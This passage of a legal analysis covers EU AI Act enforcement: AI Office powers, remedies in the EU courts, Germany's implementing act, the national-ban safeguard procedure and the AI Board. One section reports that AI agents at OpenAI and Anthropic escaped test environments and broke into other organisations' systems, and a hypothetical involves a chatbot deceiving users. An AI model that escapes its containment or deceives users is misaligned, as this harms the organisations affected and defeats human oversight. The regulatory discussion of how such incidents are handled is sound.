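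Article 75(2a) allows the authority to send a reasoned request through Denmark's single point of contact, the national authority that communicates with the AI Office. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the suspected infringement, and identify the authority making it. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. Article 75a(2) also allows a simpler request, which requires only a reason to suspect an infringement, but it sets no deadline for a reply.

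If the AI Office declines, the Act provides no appeal. The Danish government could bring an action for annulment, since member states do not have to show that an EU act affects them individually. It would still have to persuade the EU courts that the refusal has legal effects, even though the AI Office is free to decide whether to investigate. If the Danish authority is legally separate from the government, it would have to meet the stricter conditions for ordinary applicants. If the AI Office does not answer, Denmark could sue for failure to act, but it would probably obtain only an answer.

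A user the chatbot deceived is in a weaker position. The user can complain to the AI Office, but the Office does not have to open a case. To challenge a refusal in the EU courts, the user would generally have to show that the refusal concerns them directly and individually, which is difficult for one of many users. A Danish court cannot order the AI Office to act.

Under the IBM ruling, a company usually cannot challenge the opening of an AI Office investigation, but it can bring an action for annulment against a binding demand for information, an inspection decision, or the final decision and any fine. It would sue in the General Court within the usual two months.

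The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the Danish request, which requires serious consideration and, in practice, good reasons for a refusal. But unlike the opinion in Borelli, the request is not binding, so the company could not expect a Danish court to review it under that judgment. Berlusconi suggests that only the EU courts could examine it, as part of their review of the final decision. The request has even less influence than the Bank of Italy's proposal in that case, because it only asks for an investigation and does not propose the result.

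The Danish request resembles OLAF's information about Tillack, which also prompted an investigation without requiring one. But the company is better protected than Tillack was, because the AI Office must itself prove the infringement and the EU courts can review its proof. An error in the Danish request matters less if the AI Office has checked the facts.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

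The first major test of these powers concerns models. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used its new powers in August, when it asked leading developers, which it did not name, about security, safety and copyright.

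In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of inquiries into the incidents. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient. The scientific panel met on 9 October to discuss loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

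On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected organisations in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies' best legal defence may be the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Both incidents happened during testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that the Act is product legislation and that applying its powers to unreleased models raises "complex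 interpretive questions".

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. It has also said that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about another testing incident in May, which would be true only if the Act already applied. According to Bloomberg's sources, the summer incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

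The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach real systems, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. An accidental escape does not obviously fit that definition. The Commission's case is stronger if the models were already on the market, because the exemption covers only testing done before then.

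This may not be true of every model involved. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that, according to OpenAI's report, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role, but argues that the Act may still cover models that companies never release. The Act's recitals partly support this. They exclude purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, which implies that other internal uses may count. The EU courts could decide the question if either company challenged a fine or a binding request for information.

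Even if the Commission wins, withdrawing a model from the market may achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has shut that model down and now uses another. He suggests that regulators clarify which preventive measures they can require, such as limits on internet access until a safety problem is solved.

### Staff and independence

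Exclusive competence makes the AI Office's capacity more important, because national authorities cannot step in if the Office does too little. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports the Office. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but requires more resources, expertise and political backing.

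The Omnibus added a duty to give the AI Office adequate resources, subject to the EU's annual budget procedure. The AI Office can also recover the cost of its supervision from companies that break the rules, but only after it has found an infringement, and it needs experts to find one. Fines go into the general EU budget.

The AI Office's independence is harder to secure. The Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, and Austria proposed the same for the AI Office. The legislature adopted the duty to provide resources but did not guarantee independence. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the same institution proposes AI legislation, negotiates trade with the United States and fines American AI companies. In September 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also said she would bring the leading AI companies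 together to discuss slowing AI development.

Spain saw a similar conflict in the approval of high-risk systems before they reach the market, warning that the Commission would be a less independent supervisor if it also assessed whether those systems complied with the Act. The final regulation partly addresses this concern by requiring the Commission to delegate the assessments to notified bodies, the organisations that test and certify products. But the AI Office remains responsible for the assessments and later supervises the same systems.

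Keeping the AI Office inside the Commission makes it more accountable to the European Parliament, which can question the Commission and, in an extreme case, force it to resign. Parliament would have less control over the leaders of an independent agency. The courts offer less help when the AI Office does too little, because they can annul a fine but will rarely order an investigation. Parliament is therefore better placed to ask why a national request led nowhere, but it may not learn of refusals, because the AI Office does not have to publish them.

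## Where national authorities enforce and EU bodies coordinate or overrule

Most AI systems fall outside the AI Office's exclusive competence and remain under national supervision. One example is recruitment software that a company builds on another company's general-purpose model or without one. National authorities also supervise most deployers, from banks to town councils. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises EU institutions' own use of AI under Article 74(9).

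One national authority's ban on such a system can lead to a ban in all 27 member states, or the Commission can overrule it.

### Who the national authorities are

The law firm CMS counts about 2,000 market surveillance authorities and 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. Its article *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* mentions the Greek recycling agency and an economic inspectorate in Madeira among them. There are so many because the Act generally leaves AI in regulated products to the authorities that already inspect those products, and financial supervisors oversee AI in banking. The count therefore covers offices that might one day handle an AI case, whether or not they employ AI specialists.

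Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. CMS writes that they did, but Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found only eight of the 27 single points of contact on the Commission's list in March 2026. Both accounts can be true if most of the 2,000 authorities are existing product inspectorates, whereas choosing a contact point took a new political decision.

The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of the eight as awaiting final adoption. Italy had chosen its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer protection centre and Ireland a government minister. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) on 6 August, days after general enforcement began, that Denmark still had no national supervisor. At that point, therefore, no Danish authority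 could have sent the AI Office a request about a deceptive chatbot.

These delays are one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which are either safety components of regulated products or systems used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring or policing. A recital of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in both national governance and technical standards. Only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The rules for sensitive uses now apply from 2 December 2027 and those for products from 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, national authorities will mainly enforce the prohibitions and the transparency rules.

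Once the high-risk rules apply, the authorities can demand a system's documentation and training data. They can also obtain its source code if they need it to assess the system and other tests have proved insufficient. CMS doubts that most authorities could understand the code. For help, the Act lets them call on the scientific panel's experts, possibly for a fee, and on EU testing facilities.

### Germany's implementing act

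Germany also missed the 2025 deadline. The government sent its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), to parliament in March 2026, and the act took effect on 29 July. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the final text as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

Germany's implementing act makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecommunications, the single point of contact and the default market surveillance authority. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in financial services, and product inspectorates remain responsible for AI in the products they already oversee. The Länder, Germany's federal states, supervise AI in their own public bodies and in the media. A coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur advises all these authorities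 and promotes uniform answers to legal questions, but has no power under the act to overrule them. According to estimates in the bill, the agency would need 43 new posts and the yearly cost across all authorities would be €49 million, with the Länder and municipalities paying two-thirds.

Article 70 requires national authorities to work "independently, impartially and without bias". Article 74(8) is stricter for AI in policing, border control, justice and elections, where the authority must be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent guarantees. Germany created a chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur, made up of the agency's president and vice-presidents. The chamber accepts no instructions and reports to the Bundestag every year.

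The same people also lead the rest of the agency, whose AI work the bill places under the digital ministry's supervision. In 2010 the Court of Justice ruled against Germany because the Länder supervised data protection authorities that EU law required to act with "complete independence". The AI Act sets a weaker requirement for ordinary market surveillance, so ministerial supervision may be lawful there.

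The rule on tax and customs authorities is harder to defend. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax or customs authority is using AI unlawfully, it can enforce the Act only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two do not agree by the agency's deadline, the ministry takes over the case and supervises its own administration. This seems hard to reconcile with even the weaker wording of Article 70.

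### From a national ban to an EU decision

The joint procedure under Article 79 (consolidated text published by Osborne Clarke) starts when a single national authority has sufficient reason to think an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company fails to do so, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system on its national market. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, giving its reasons and the company's arguments.

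The Commission and the other authorities have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the Act treats the measure as justified and the other authorities must restrict the system on their markets too.

An objection opens the Union safeguard procedure under Article 81. The Commission consults the national authority and the company, then decides whether the measure is justified. It must decide within six months of the original notification, or within 60 days for prohibited practices, so a late objection leaves it less time. If the Commission approves the measure, every member state must take appropriate restrictive measures; otherwise, the state that imposed it must withdraw it.

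An objection moves the decision to EU level, as it did for novel foods under the 1997 regulation. A novel food stayed off the market until that decision, whereas under the AI Act the first state's ban already applies. Under Article 82, the Commission reviews national measures against high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, even if nobody objects. For AI in products, equivalent procedures in product law can replace all of these steps.

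### An emotion-recognition tool at work

Suppose an Italian company sells software that detects stress in workers' faces, and the AI Office has no competence over it. The AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The company argues that its software prevents accidents among crane operators, while Germany's Bundesnetzagentur believes that employers use it to monitor performance.

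| Date | Step | Court |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The Bundesnetzagentur orders the company to withdraw the software by 22 February | German administrative courts |
| 1 March | It bans the software in Germany and notifies the Commission and the other states | German administrative courts |
| By 31 March | The Italian authority objects, citing the safety exception | Probably no separate challenge |
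| By 30 April | The Commission decides whether the German ban is justified | General Court |
| Afterwards | The other states restrict the software, or Germany lifts its ban | Courts of the state concerned |

If the case concerned a transparency rule, the last day for objections would be 1 June and the Commission would have until 1 September.

Italy's objection helps the company, so the company has no reason to challenge it. A worker who challenged it would probably fail, because the objection does not bind the Commission. Under the reasoning in Berlusconi, only the EU courts could examine the objection, when they review the Commission's decision.

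Machinery law has a similar safeguard clause, and the General Court applied it in CSF v Commission (T-337/13). Denmark had banned a small Italian earth-moving machine because it lacked a structure to protect the driver from falling objects, and the Commission declared the ban justified. In 2015 the court accepted that the manufacturer could challenge the Commission's decision, but dismissed the case on its merits. The software company should therefore be able to sue if the Commission approves the German ban, since the other states must then impose restrictions and can choose only their form. Given the TWD ruling, it should sue within two months and not wait for a national case.

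If the Commission rejects the ban, Germany can bring an action for annulment. The workers whose faces the software scans would struggle to bring one, because they would have to show that the decision concerns them individually. Article 81 also does not require the Commission to consult them.

The German and EU cases can also produce conflicting results. Suppose the Commission declares the ban justified, and a German court then annuls the ban because the Bundesnetzagentur broke a purely German procedural rule. The EU courts would not annul the Commission's decision for a breach of German law, so the decision would still oblige every member state to act. Germany might have to impose a new ban, and the company would gain little from winning in the German court.

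If nobody objects, there is no Commission decision to challenge. The company can sue in Germany, but it may also have to sue in every other state that restricts the software. The Act does not specify whether the courts in those states may question the German finding or must accept it as justified. They could refer the question to the Court of Justice, but by then the German measure would have gained EU-wide effect because 26 authorities did not object, and no EU body would have examined it.

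The Act also does not specify what happens if the Commission misses its deadline. In the late 1990s, Germany banned an inhaler invented by Christoph Klein and notified the Commission under the safeguard clause for medical devices, but the Commission never made a decision. The Court of Justice held in 2015 that it should have made one. Klein's claim for damages eventually failed because he could not prove that the Commission's inaction had caused his losses. The AI Act's fixed deadlines would make it easier to prove that the Commission was late, but not that the delay caused a loss.

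### The AI Board

The AI Board has one representative from each member state, appointed for a three-year term that can be renewed once. One of the representatives chairs the Board. The European Data Protection Supervisor attends as an observer, and the AI Office attends without a vote. The representatives adopt the Board's rules of procedure, including its voting rules, by a two-thirds majority.

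The AI Office also acts as the Board's secretariat. It convenes meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda, so the Board depends for its daily work on the body it advises. The Board discussed the Commission's enforcement work in September 2026, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026). It met again on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*.

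Under Article 66, the Board shares expertise, helps align national practice and issues opinions and recommendations on its own initiative or at the Commission's request. The market surveillance authorities meet in a standing sub-group to discuss their work. Under the EU treaties, opinions and recommendations are not binding, and nobody can bring an action for annulment against them.

The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it adopts guidance on how providers monitor high-risk systems after sale. But Article 81 gives the Board no role in a dispute over a national ban. The scientific panel, whose members the Commission selects, supports the AI Office there instead.

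### The data protection model

The European Data Protection Board can settle disputes between national authorities with a binding decision, as it did in the WhatsApp case. Such a decision normally requires a two-thirds majority. The AI Board cannot do this, and the AI Act gives the equivalent power to the Commission.

Independence is the best argument for a stronger AI Board. National authorities must be independent, yet the Commission, a political institution, can overrule them. A binding vote by the Board would leave the decision to the member states' representatives. Since the WhatsApp judgment, a company could challenge the Board's decision directly if it left the national authority no discretion. A stronger Board could also respond when a national authority does too little. The safeguard procedure begins only after an authority has restricted a system, so no one can use it against an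 authority that finds nothing wrong, but under the GDPR other authorities can object to a draft decision that finds no infringement.

The GDPR needs a board that can overrule national authorities partly because one lead authority usually handles a cross-border case, and its inaction can hold up the others. Under the AI Act, each authority can act on its own market without waiting for a lead. The AI Board's members also represent member states and need not come from an independent authority, so a vote among them could be as political as a Commission decision. Speed also matters, because the Commission has 60 days to rule on a prohibited practice, while the WhatsApp investigation under the GDPR took more than two and a half years.

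Giving the AI Board binding powers would do little for independence as the Board is now composed. The case for such powers would be stronger if independent market surveillance authorities held the votes, as data protection authorities do on the European Data Protection Board.

### Joint investigations, shared files and complaints

Under Article 74(11), national authorities can investigate together, with or without the Commission, when a category of high-risk systems presents a serious risk in at least two member states. The AI Office helps coordinate the work, and the Board can support it if the authorities agree. The Act gives the joint team no power to issue its own decisions. Each authority acts under its own powers, but a company may not be able to tell which authority made a particular finding. Eliantonio describes this difficulty in joint inspections.

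Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents on sensitive high-risk systems under Article 77. They now request these documents from the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. If the documents do not show whether a system discriminates, the authority that requested them can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

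Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights, including the right to sue a data protection authority that does not update them on their complaint for three months. Under the AI Act, access to a court depends on national law. Germany lets people send all complaints to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must forward them to the competent authority and tell the complainant which authority that is.

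### A ban based on the AI Office's information

A national authority may be unable to judge a high-risk system without information about the model inside it. If the authority has tried and failed to get that information, Article 75(3) allows it to ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days.

Suppose Germany's Bundesnetzagentur is examining recruitment software that a small company has built on a large developer's model. The AI Office sends it test results suggesting that the model ranks women lower, and the Bundesnetzagentur bans the software. The company believes the tests are wrong.

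As in Tillack's case, an EU body has supplied information and a national authority has acted on it. The company probably could not bring an action for annulment against the transfer, because the information does not bind the German authority. But the Bundesnetzagentur must itself evaluate the software, hear the company and give reasons. Nothing in the Act requires a German court to accept the AI Office's findings, so the court can review the evidence and ask for an expert opinion, which gives the company better protection than Tillack had.

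The company's main difficulty is likely to be getting access to the evidence. The test results may contain the developer's trade secrets, which the authorities must protect under Article 78, and the developer may be a competitor of the company. The AI Office also chooses which results to send, so the company and the German court might be unaware of contrary results. The court could ask for them, but the Act sets out no procedure for this.

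The problem is greater if another state objects to the ban. The Commission would then decide whether the ban was justified, even though the ban was based on information from the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The German court could not declare that decision invalid, so the company would have to dispute the test results before the EU courts.
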